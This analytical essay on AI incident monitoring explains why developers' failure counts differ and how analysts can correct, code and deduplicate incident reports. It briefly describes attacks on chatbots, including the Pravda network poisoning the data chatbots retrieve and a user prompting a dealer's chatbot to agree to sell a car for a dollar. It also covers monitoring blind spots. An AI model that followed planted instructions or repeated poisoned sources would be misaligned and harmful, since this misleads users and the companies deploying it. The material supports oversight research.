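B may have good reasons for its lower detection rate. A typical detector gives each conversation a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also sends more harmless conversations to reviewers, who may already have more alerts than they can read. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers record false alarms and misses and readjust their thresholds regularly, including after every major change to the system. This is good practice, but each adjustment can change the count.

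If B installs A's detector next quarter, its reports will double from 450 to 900 even though its model has not changed. If several developers buy the same improved detector at about the same time, their reports will rise together, and the increase will look to the analyst like a cross-model pattern.

Trends are more reliable than levels as long as detection methods stay the same. If true failures double at both companies, both counts also double, A's from 900 to 1,800 and B's from 450 to 900. Mengesha and colleagues favour trends because a stable bias largely cancels out. For a regulator looking for sudden shared failures, trends may be the most useful information in incompatible figures, and recovering them only requires each developer to say when its detection methods changed.

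### What a published detection rate can repair

A detector's sensitivity is the share of true failures that it catches. If both developers published their detectors' sensitivity, the analyst could divide 900 by 0.9 and 450 by 0.45 and get 1,000 true failures in each case.

This works because staff have removed the false alarms. For raw, unreviewed flags there is a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models that grade other models' output. In terms of the false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags, it is

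true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) made a similar correction in a study of 2,977 UK police incident logs. A language model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of the logs. Human reviewers checked some of its labels and found that it flagged too many logs. The corrected estimate was 22.9% (95% confidence interval 19.4% to 26.7%).

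The correction is much less dependable for rare failures. If A's detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and A's raw total is 1,900. If A estimates this false-positive rate at 0.5 per 10,000, the formula gives about 1,560 true failures. At 1.5 per 10,000, it gives about 440. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) confirms that for rare violations, uncertainty about the false-positive rate outweighs the other uncertainties, and that reducing it takes a large number of verified harmless cases. Staff would have to check about a million harmless conversations to measure A's rate to within a fifth, which is far more work than reading the 1,900 flagged ones.

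Sensitivity is also hard to measure, because missed failures are so rare among unflagged conversations. A's detector misses 100 failures in almost 10 million unflagged conversations, so a random check of 10,000 would probably find none. Developers therefore need a test set of known failures, but if each builds its own, the results may not be comparable either. For example, A might measure 90% sensitivity on blatant deletions while B measures 45% on subtle ones.

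Running both detectors on one shared test set solves this. For example, if the set contains 200 known failures, A's detector might catch 180 and B's 90. Allowing for the small size of the test, the analyst would then estimate between about 960 and 1,060 true failures for A, and between about 870 and 1,180 for B. These ranges overlap, so the apparent twofold difference between the developers disappears.

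The shared set does not have to match real use exactly. If its failures were unusually easy to detect, the detectors might catch 98% and 49% of them, and the corrected counts would be 918 each. Both counts would be too low, but they would still show that the two companies have the problem to the same degree.

A shared test set has to be equally fair to both detectors. An English test set would favor developer A if developer B's customers mostly write in Korean. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one calibration can be used for several models only if the detector behaves the same way on each, and that the correction becomes unstable when a detector is barely better than guessing. Developers might also tune their detectors to the test set once they have seen it, so somebody would have to keep part of it secret and replace it periodically.

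### Failures that no correction brings back

Even with a perfect correction, the analyst would know only that B had missed about 550 failures, not what they were. She needs those details to find out whether other developers' models fail in the same way.

Monitoring often misses particular kinds of failure. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared automated checks with a full human review of simulated conversations with an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, of which the checks had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the checks flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Dividing by the checks' sensitivity can't correct that count, because zero divided by any sensitivity is still zero.

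The checks were best at catching mistakes visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language. They missed mistakes that appeared only over several turns, such as an agent losing track of what was in the customer's basket. The study covers one product, and nine problems are too few to estimate the share caught precisely (the 95% interval is 6% to 55%), but the explanation for the misses is unusually well documented.

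A language model in the system graded each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faulty order confirmations or baskets, and the model filed 113 of those under brand voice because it had no better category. The notes did not affect the pass-or-fail result, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. The company could therefore have truthfully reported either 0 or 125 suspect conversations out of 220.

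Blind spots like these make shared failures especially hard to find. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. If eight developers use similar language models as detectors, all eight may miss the same kind of failure, and none of their reports would include it.

### What developers disclose

Public documents give an analyst little help in making such corrections. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety and security frameworks of 11 developers and recorded whether each described a given practice clearly, vaguely or not at all.

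| Practice | Clear | Vague | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| User monitoring | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Output monitoring | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Red teaming (staged attacks) | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Staff escalation and whistle-blowing | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Tracing outputs or use downstream | 2 | 0 | 9 |

All 11 developers mention monitoring their models' outputs, but five, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, do so only in general terms. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly describe any way to trace what happens downstream. This is a serious gap for anyone studying common dependencies, because a base model's developer may not know which products have inherited the model's faults.

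The survey covers only what the companies chose to publish in these frameworks, which Sidhu and colleagues stress is not everything they do internally. For example, Anthropic's framework doesn't mention user monitoring, but the company has a tool called Clio for studying how people use its models. Even a clear description does not make figures comparable. The survey's summaries contain no detection rates, sampling rates or log retention periods, so two developers with identical entries could still differ as much as A and B.

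Some developers may not know these numbers themselves. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and found no trusted standards for monitoring methods or tools. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another complained that people in the field ignore the uncertainty in their own measurements.

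Rao and colleagues list several problems that make detection rates hard to establish. Developers lack verified examples of right and wrong outputs, which may arrive late, be expensive or never exist. They also have no agreed baselines and struggle to tell when performance has drifted. Logs may be fragmented in systems spread over many servers. Companies also calculate metrics differently for each use, which one participant said prevented them from building common monitoring tools.

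The report collects experts' concerns and does not measure how common each problem is. Still, it suggests that requiring developers to publish their detectors' sensitivity would have little effect until somebody built the test sets. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 of the EU AI Act nor the code of practice for general-purpose models specifies how developers should analyse their monitoring data.

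### Evidence that stays private

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does, and their accounts give some idea of how misleading the public record can be. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one such account in October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examines Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developer intends. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, while the public received a redacted one.

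The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because of its models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator relying on the public version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring's sensitivity and been too easily reassured by a low count.

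This is one review of one company, and it doesn't quantify the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal use of its models. That monitoring may work better or worse than its monitoring of customers. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

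Companies differ in how much information they withhold. In spring 2026, METR assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research rather than monitoring, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

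Readers can at least use such statements to judge how far to trust the published evidence, but most monitoring figures come with no equivalent. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. A detector's sensitivity on a shared test set would be one such claim, and a developer could let an outside reviewer check it without publishing any conversations.

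### Differences of format and of measurement

Some of these mismatches are differences of format, where the developers recorded the same information but expressed it differently. An analyst with the right details can convert one figure into the other. Other mismatches are differences of measurement, where one developer observed something that the other did not, and no conversion can supply the missing observation. A useful test is whether B could work out A's kind of figure from the records B still has.

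Most of the choices described above can produce either kind of difference, depending on what the developer kept.

| Choice | An analyst can translate if she has | She cannot if |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Totals for messages, conversations and users | Nobody linked repeated failures to the same user |
| Definition | The details of each event | Reviewers recorded only yes or no |
| Sampling | The sampling rule and rate | The sample left out the relevant kind of use |
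| Detector | Error rates from a shared test, for totals only | She needs the missed cases themselves |
| Model version | Counts for each version | The logs do not name the version |
| Logging | The dates and products that the logs cover | The developer deleted the logs or never made them |

The coffee-ordering agent had problems of both format and measurement. The 113 notes filed under brand voice were a format problem, because the text survived and anyone could refile it under a better heading. The defects the grader missed were a measurement problem, and Zhang and colleagues could find them only because the full conversations were still available to read.

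Old conversations are therefore more useful to an analyst than completed forms. She can apply a new form, a new definition or a better detector to last year's conversations, whereas last year's forms contain only the information they requested at the time. Keeping every conversation would be hard to reconcile with users' privacy. A small random sample, stored securely with the model version attached, would expose far fewer people and still allow a recount of common failures. It would be of little use for recounting rare ones, because a sample of one conversation in 1,000 would preserve only about one of A's 1,000 failures.

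## Putting reports into common categories

Incident reports rarely include the conversations behind them. An analyst usually has only a page of prose, a press article or a completed form for each incident, and has to decide which reports describe the same kind of failure. The standard method is coding, in which she reads each report and labels it from a fixed list, following a written rule for each label. In the earlier example, four developers filed a failure as "unauthorised action" and four filed it as "tool error". If she read all 24 reports and gave them the same label, they would set off her alarm.

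*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes how engineers coded 156 incidents by root cause. Two people labelled about a fifth of the records using a draft rulebook, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each, and a second round of labelling on 31 incidents tested whether the rules produced consistent labels. An analyst who receives reports from several companies should also keep the original text next to each code, so that she can recode it if the categories change. She needs a code for "not stated", because a report that doesn't mention an attack doesn't rule one out.

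### What the existing schemes classify

A taxonomy supplies the labels for sorting reports. Most AI incident taxonomies classify either the harm or the cause, and few cover the method of an attack.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the broadest reporting form. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects the form's 29 criteria from 88 in four existing sources. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's relation to the incident, severity and type of harm. The date, the developer, and the system's name and version are optional. Two countries could therefore follow the framework and still be unable to tell whether their reports concern the same model.

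*Adding structure to AI harm* (2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, sets out a framework for classifying AI harm. It defines AI harm as harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour that an entity suffers or could suffer. The framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Users can adapt the framework by adding their own categories, so two organisations using it may have different lists.

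The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy classifies the causes of incidents. Its coders record what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault caused each one. Sidhu and colleagues explain that coders mark each label as "known" or "potential" so that readers can separate established causes from informed guesses.

Researchers at MIT maintain two taxonomies of AI risks. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as misinformation and malicious use, divided into 24 subdomains. The timing label is almost useless for monitoring because an earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* coded only 2% of incidents as arising before release.

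AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, records the system involved, its developer, operator and purpose, and the issues and harms. It covers disputes about AI as well as specific events, so some entries have no counterpart in an incident report.

European reporting forms are closer to what an investigator needs. The code of practice for general-purpose models calls for the dates of a serious incident, the harm, the chain of events and the model involved. It also calls for a root-cause analysis covering the inputs used and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The European Commission published a draft reporting template for high-risk systems in September 2025.

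The AI Incident Database displays labels from CSET, GMF and MIT side by side. Its *List of taxonomies* makes the contributors responsible for them. Sidhu and colleagues note that none of the schemes covers the whole database, and defend having several because they answer different questions. The most complete coding is automated. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, used a language model to apply the MIT taxonomies and a severity scale to the full set of reports. The tracker that grew out of this work now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

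### One incident under six schemes

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites called Pravda in 33% of its tests. This case is a good test of the schemes because the pattern appears across models and is publicly documented.

The MIT labels below appear in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 968*. The other labels are ones a careful coder could plausibly choose, and the last column gives a second reading that is just as easy to defend.

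| Scheme | Label | Other defensible label |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal | Human, intentional, after release | AI, unintentional, after release |
| MIT domain | Malicious use: disinformation at scale | Misinformation: false or misleading information |
| OECD | Harm to the public interest; AI a contributing factor | Harm to fundamental rights; intentional misuse |
| CSET | Intangible harm | No AI harm, if nobody can identify who was harmed |
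| GMF | Potential cause: manipulated training data | Potential cause: manipulated search results |
| MITRE ATLAS (attack techniques) | Poisoning of training data | Poisoning of retrieved material |

The choice between the two MIT readings depends on whose behaviour the coder describes. The network's operators spread propaganda on purpose, while the chatbots repeated it by mistake. If one developer reports the campaign and another reports its chatbot's wrong answers, the reports will fall under different domains.

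The disagreement about the cause comes from the source material. The database's summary describes manipulation of training data, but NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes manipulation of the data that chatbots retrieve. A coder who sees only the summary will therefore confidently choose the wrong cause. The remedy depends on the cause. A developer can block a website from search results in an afternoon, but removing its influence from a trained model may require more training.

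The record's other fields have problems too. Its incident date is 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, chosen as an approximate start for the wider campaign. A chart of chatbot failures by incident date would therefore place this one nine months before ChatGPT's release. The record lists eleven AI systems for ten chatbots because ChatGPT and GPT-4o, one of the models it ran on, have separate entries. It also lists ten developers, which suggests ten independent failures, but Microsoft's Copilot runs on OpenAI's models.

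The database is unusually helpful in keeping the ten chatbots together. The OECD's incident monitor, which collects news stories automatically, has several records of this kind of failure:

- OECD's *Russian Propaganda Infiltrates Major AI Chatbots* (2025) covers the same NewsGuard report.
- OECD's *French AI Chatbot Mistral Amplifies State-Sponsored Disinformation* (2026) covers tests in which one chatbot repeated Russian, Chinese and Iranian propaganda more than half the time.
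- OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026) covers a campaign using thousands of fake sites.
- OECD's *AI Chatbot Claude Cites Russian Disinformation Sources in News Responses* (2026) covers a study in Germany.

Somebody who searched for failures of Mistral's chatbot would find the second record and might never see the fourth. Merging all four records would also be a mistake, because they describe different tests and at least two campaigns. The analyst needs to keep the events separate and link them by their shared cause. The AI Incident Database does this by hand. For example, an editor added a note to an earlier audit, which tested ten chatbots with 570 prompts, pointing readers to the Pravda record and warning that the two overlap.

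A second public case shows how a label can hide an attack. In December 2023, a user instructed a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to "agree" to sell him a new car for a dollar. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 622* describes the manipulation in its summary, but the automatic MIT labels are "AI", "unintentional" and "lack of capability or robustness". Those labels are reasonable for the chatbot's behaviour. But if the same trick worked on another company's chatbot and a coder filed that case under malicious use, a search for either category would miss one of the two cases.

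### What a crosswalk loses

An analyst who has no time to reread reports that are already coded can convert the codes with a crosswalk, a table that matches one taxonomy's categories to another's. This crosswalk matches four MIT subdomains to the OECD's types of harm.

| MIT subdomain | Possible OECD harm types | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Public interest; fundamental rights | Whether somebody spread propaganda or spied on people |
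| False or misleading information | Physical; psychological; economic; public interest | That a false answer led to the harm |
| Compromise of privacy | Fundamental rights; psychological; reputational | That personal information leaked |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Any | The technical failure |

Most rows have several possible translations because the two schemes classify different things. A wrong answer can injure somebody if it's about medicine, or cost them money if it's about tax. The MIT label doesn't show the type of harm, so the analyst has to guess or return to the report.

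Even when two schemes classify the same thing, reports can be translated reliably only from narrower categories to broader ones. Reports coded as "bad medical advice" or "bad legal advice" both fit into "bad advice". To split the broad category again, an analyst could read a sample and divide the total in proportion. If 60% of the sample is medical, she would estimate that 24 of 40 reports are medical and 16 are legal.

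That is a fair estimate of the totals as long as the proportions stay the same. If legal failures double to 32 the next quarter while medical failures stay at 24, the total rises to 56, and the old proportions divide it into about 34 medical and 22 legal. The doubling in legal failures then appears as a 40% rise in both categories. Drawing a new sample each quarter would reduce the error, but the analyst still could not use the crosswalk to identify the legal reports and compare their details.

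A crosswalk between reporting categories is most useful for estimating rough totals and deciding which reports to read. Analysts looking for a shared failure need to code the original text of the reports.

### Where schemes record the attack and the model

The failures described earlier suggest that a report should identify the attack technique, the underlying model and its version, and any other models affected. Harm taxonomies cover all three poorly, so an analyst has to look up the attack technique in security catalogues.

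MITRE ATLAS, maintained by an American non-profit, is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Each technique has a code, so two reports that describe a jailbreak in different words can carry the same code. Each entry in AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, describes a weakness rather than a harm, and can name several affected models or datasets.

Older catalogues of software flaws are less suited to AI. The best known, CVE, gives each newly found flaw a number. *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) points out that weaknesses in AI models are often well known, but it is unclear whether anyone exploits them in practice. A report of exactly what an attacker did is therefore more useful than another entry saying that models are vulnerable.

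| Scheme | Attack technique | Model and version | Other models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD criteria | Free text only | Optional | No separate field |
| CSET framework | No | System, not necessarily version | No separate field |
| GMF | Only as a broad technical cause | Type of technology | No |
| MIT taxonomies | No | No | No |
| AIAAIC | No separate field | System name | No separate field |
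| EU code of practice | Inputs and bypassed safeguards | Model involved | No, though it covers related patterns in the developer's own monitoring |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | In case descriptions | In case descriptions |
| AVID | Type of weakness | Affected model | Yes |

The OECD form's closest equivalent to a field for other models is a question about incidents caused by several AI systems interacting. A jailbreak that works separately on five chatbots involves no interaction between them, so a coder following the form would leave that field empty. The form also has an optional field for steps to reproduce the incident. If a developer pastes the text of an attack there, that field could be more useful for detecting a shared jailbreak than the other 28.

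A technique code alone would not be enough either. ATLAS has one category for jailbreaks of language models, which covers thousands of different attacks. An analyst can use the code to narrow the search, then compare the wording of the attacks. This would have worked for the 63 near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found.

### A dictionary with several levels

Drug regulators faced a similar problem with symptoms. If one patient reports feeling queasy and another reports nausea, an analyst has to count the two reports together without also counting every other stomach complaint. Regulators use MedDRA, a medical dictionary with five levels, to do this. The AI column below is invented to show how an equivalent might work.

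| MedDRA level | Drug example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | Agent exceeded its instructions |
| High-level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | Destructive action |
| High-level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | Loss of data |
| Preferred term | Nausea | Unrequested file deletion |
| Lowest-level term | Feeling queasy | Wiped my folder |

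The lowest level has tens of thousands of terms close to what people write in reports, and each belongs to exactly one preferred term. Coders choose the lowest-level term that best matches the report, and the dictionary links it to the levels above. Analysts can then count reports at any level without recoding them.

The choice of level can decide whether she notices a problem. Suppose she normally expects 12 reports of unrequested deletions a quarter and receives 24, as in the earlier example. At the preferred-term level, which is the middle one, chance would produce a count that high about 0.15% of the time, so her 1% alarm would go off. If she counted only the lowest-level terms, and the reports were split evenly among four wordings, each would have 6 reports where she expected 3. That happens by chance about 8% of the time, too often to set off the alarm. If she counted the whole top-level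 class, which normally receives 60 reports, she would have 72. A count at least that high happens by chance about 7% of the time, so the alarm would not go off there either.

She will not know the right level in advance, so she may want to check several, at the cost of more false alarms.

MedDRA also lets a preferred term belong to more than one branch. Influenza, for example, is under both infections and respiratory disorders. One branch is marked as primary so that influenza is counted only once in totals, but a search of either branch finds it. An AI dictionary could treat "repeats planted propaganda" the same way, under both malicious use and false information. MedDRA's standardised queries also collect terms from anywhere in the dictionary that might indicate one condition. A similar query for prompt injection could gather reports of data leaks, unauthorised payments and deleted files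 for a human to check.

Under another MedDRA rule, coders record what the report contains and do not add their own diagnosis. This rule would have helped with the Pravda case. A coder who read only that chatbots had repeated propaganda would have recorded the repetition and marked the cause as "not stated".

These benefits depend on regular updates. A permanent organisation maintains MedDRA, issues new versions twice a year and publishes guidance on choosing terms. AI categories would probably need at least as much revision. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods written before modern language models would now put most incidents under "other", but that constant revision makes old and new counts hard to compare. The MIT scheme already has a small version of this problem, since the AI Incident Database lists 23 subdomains and the current version has 24.

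### How often human coders agree

A code is useful for counting only if different people would assign it to the same report. The usual measure of this agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the error consistency described earlier and uses the same scale. The correction matters when one category is much more common than the others. If 98% of incidents arise after release, two coders who assigned the timing label at random in that proportion would agree 96% of the time.

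| Study | Material | What people coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) | Internal records | Symptom, cause and fix | 0.92, 0.93 and 0.89 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Incident records from AI services | Four types of root cause | Kappa 0.89 |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Public database | Whether an incident fits a precise question | Kappa 0.56 and 0.68 |
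| MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) | Public database | EU risk level | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| The same update | Public database | Severity of ten types of harm | Weighted kappa 0.31 |

Weighted kappa penalises two coders more when their ratings are further apart, so the 0.31 already includes partial credit for ratings that were close but not identical.

Engineers working from operational records agreed with each other much more than researchers working from press accounts, probably partly because an operational record usually contains the results of an investigation, while a news story may report only that something went wrong. The tasks also differed. The engineers had few categories and had refined their rules together, and the cloud study reported the best result after several rounds of labelling. The public-database tests were also small, and the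 MIT team used two reviewers and ten incidents.

Severity seems especially hard to code, so an analyst who reads only the reports rated most severe may be relying on the least dependable label. Coding what happened should be easier, though a report often describes a sequence of events. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorted 20 incidents into six classes and had a second person do the same. The second coder, whose own work the paper cites, agreed on every incident but flagged four as ambiguous. In two of those, a chatbot had invented legal advice or citations, so the mechanism was a model error and the consequence was legal liability. A form with separate fields for mechanism and consequence would have let the coder record both.

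According to the AI Incident Database, CSET tries to reduce such errors by having two people code each incident independently, followed by peer review and random checks. This is sound practice but slow, which helps explain why CSET's labels cover only part of the database.

### Coding by language models

Language models can sort thousands of reports into categories in a day. The evidence suggests that good models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another, which is a modest standard when people often disagree.

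Mengesha and colleagues compared a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with panels of three and four people. The task was to decide whether incidents matched a question about injuries from self-driving cars or one about chatbots and self-harm.

| Decision | Model and human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: overall match | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Cars: right kind of event | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Chatbots: overall match | 0.81 | 0.68 |
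| Chatbots: right people or conversations at risk | 0.41 | 0.51 |

The model did better than the human baseline on the overall decision but worse on some parts of it, and much worse on whether the right kind of event had occurred. An analyst who wanted to know what happened would therefore get less reliable information than the overall score suggests. The paper calls the test a sanity check. It ran one model once, and in one pair the model agreed perfectly with a person, which may mean that the person had seen the model's answers.

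The MIT pilot tested eight models on five taxonomies. Several matched or beat the human baseline on harm severity, domain and cause. Four did worse than chance on the EU risk level until the team clarified the instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies. However, the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to revise them, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents.

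The pilot also used a lenient human baseline. It compared the models with the consensus that the two reviewers reached after discussion, but compared the reviewers with each other before discussion. Suppose the reviewers agreed on six incidents out of ten, and the consensus matched each of them on two of the remaining four. Each reviewer would then match the consensus on eight. A model that matched it on seven would beat the human baseline of six but do worse than either reviewer.

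In larger tests, accuracy depended on the category. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to classify how organisations had tried to repair the damage in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. For the 200 incidents that people had also labelled, the model matched the human labels for the type of action 87% of the time and for the people involved 79% of the time.

Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, had three language models sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk. They measured precision, the share of reports under a label that belong there. Precision was 93% for prompt injection and 13% for attacks on the numerical indexes that AI systems use to look up text. It was 31% for exposure of hidden instructions, because attackers often expose those instructions to write a better injection, and the models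 confused the two. When the researchers applied the scheme to 46 incidents that another group had collected, they reproduced only 26% of the labels.

All 323 dedicated precision checks used entries from software vulnerability databases, so the accuracy of the labels on news-style reports, which make up much of the public record, is unknown. Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, so a vote among three models gives less assurance than a vote among three independent readers.

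An analyst can still detect a doubling in relevant reports when coders miss some of them, but wrongly included reports can hide it. Suppose coders find 70% of the relevant reports and add no wrong ones. Instead of 24 reports where she expects 12, the analyst has about 17 where she expects 8.4. Chance would produce a count that high only 0.6% of the time, so her 1% alarm still goes off. If half the reports under the label in a normal quarter are also wrong, she expects 16.8 and receives about 25, because only the relevant reports have doubled. A count that high occurs by chance about 4% of the time, so the alarm does not go off. The best use of a person's time is therefore to read the reports under a suspicious label and discard the wrong ones, which would restore the signal.

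Classifications also need to be consistent over time. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in repeated runs 94% of the time, while Haiku 4.5, the least consistent model in the MIT pilot, did so 69% of the time. Replacing one model with another partway through a series can create a jump in the counts, just as a developer's new detector can. Running the new model over all the old reports fixes this. Human coders would need months to do the same, which is perhaps the strongest argument for using a language model.

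### Facts that coding cannot restore

Neither people nor software can recover facts that nobody recorded when they code reports. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used keywords and other automated checks to code 480 incidents against nine provisions of EU law and American guidance. They judged that the EU's data-protection law applied to 219 of the incidents. In 92.2% of those, the public record lacked enough evidence to decide whether anybody had complied.

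The same study classified 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant with the EU AI Act's monitoring duty because the reports contained no evidence of monitoring. But journalists seldom describe a company's monitoring plan, and many of the incidents happened before the duty existed. The study treated missing information mostly as non-compliance under the AI Act but as "insufficient evidence" under the other law, which accounts for much of the difference between the two results.

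Severity scales can hide missing information in the same way. The lowest level in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. A harm that the reporter didn't know about therefore gets the same rating as one that was negligible.

GMF coders may use supplementary information about a system when a report lacks technical details, according to the AI Incident Database. For example, if a developer's release notes show that a chatbot changed models on 3 March, a failure on 10 March probably involved the new one. The inference is weaker if the developer moved only a tenth of its traffic to the new model at first. Supplementary information can't identify a library hidden inside the product or recover the text of an attack that the developer has deleted.

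Coding reports after developers file them can therefore replace a common form for some purposes. Coders can usually identify the kind of harm, the product and the general course of events, so they can group related reports that developers filed under different names. They are much less likely to be able to identify the model version, the shared component or the exact attack, the details most likely to explain why several products failed together.

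The analyst may not need those details in every report. Suppose 24 dosage complaints arrive about the eight medical chatbots, and only six name the version of the unit-reading library. All six name the same version, which handles 40% of the chatbots' use. If the version had nothing to do with the complaints, and the six were otherwise a fair sample, this would happen only 0.4^6, or about 0.4%, of the time. She could learn where to look from those six reports. Without any version numbers, she would learn only that the chatbots were getting doses wrong, even if all 24 reports were well coded.

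## Counting incidents and the use behind them

Suppose the analyst expected 12 dosage complaints about the medical chatbots but finds 24, all now carrying the same code. She still has to find out how many separate events they describe, how many events nobody reported, and whether people used the chatbots more this quarter.

### Linking reports of one event

A single event can lead to a report from the developer, another from the hospital that used the product, several press articles and a lawsuit. A shared event number would make these easy to link, but without a common format the analyst has to match them by their details.

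Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, merged duplicate records in a catalogue of failures and security flaws in AI agents. They collected 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, then looked for candidates that shared an identifier, a source, a quotation, or a company and date, or that had similar titles. A curator read every proposed match. They merged 115 duplicates, about a fifth of the total, which left 487 records. They also recorded which candidates went into each record so that others can check each decision.

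Duplicates distort a test even when they are equally common every quarter. If each event produces two complaints, the analyst's 24 complaints represent 12 events, compared with her usual 6. Chance produces a count that high about 2% of the time, not the 0.15% she would calculate by treating each complaint as a separate event, so an alarm set at 1% should not go off. A change in the number of duplicates can also create a false signal. If she normally receives one complaint about each of 12 events, and publicity raises that to two, she will have 24 complaints without any new fault.

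### One incident or many

Merging cases can also go too far. If the same faulty library caused all 24 wrong doses, someone could reasonably count them as one incident, but a count of one would not set off any alarm.

Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people or products. Existing collections use different rules. Kumar and colleagues record a whole attack campaign once. They record a security flaw and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question about harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counts each harmful event or continuing episode once, together with any lawsuits that follow. Mengesha and colleagues keep a database's entries as they are but estimate how many cases of harm each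 one covers.

The library fault could therefore count as one fault, eight affected products or 24 wrong doses. These numbers are all useful, and the analyst can keep all three by linking each report to an event and each event to a suspected cause. She should test for an unusual rise in the number of events, because the Poisson calculation assumes that each count is a separate event, and then group the events by cause. She also has to use the same counting rule every quarter, because changing it could alter the count even if safety stayed the same.

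### Why two databases differ sixfold

When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two best-known public collections in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents, more than six times as many, and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Articles and documents that people submit | Automatic worldwide news feed |
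| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| Events without harm | Includes near harm among incidents | Lists hazards separately |
| Grouping | Editors combine reports | Software groups articles, mainly within four days |

Much of the gap comes from how the two find their material. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they come across. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then check about 1,000 AI-related events a day for incidents and hazards.

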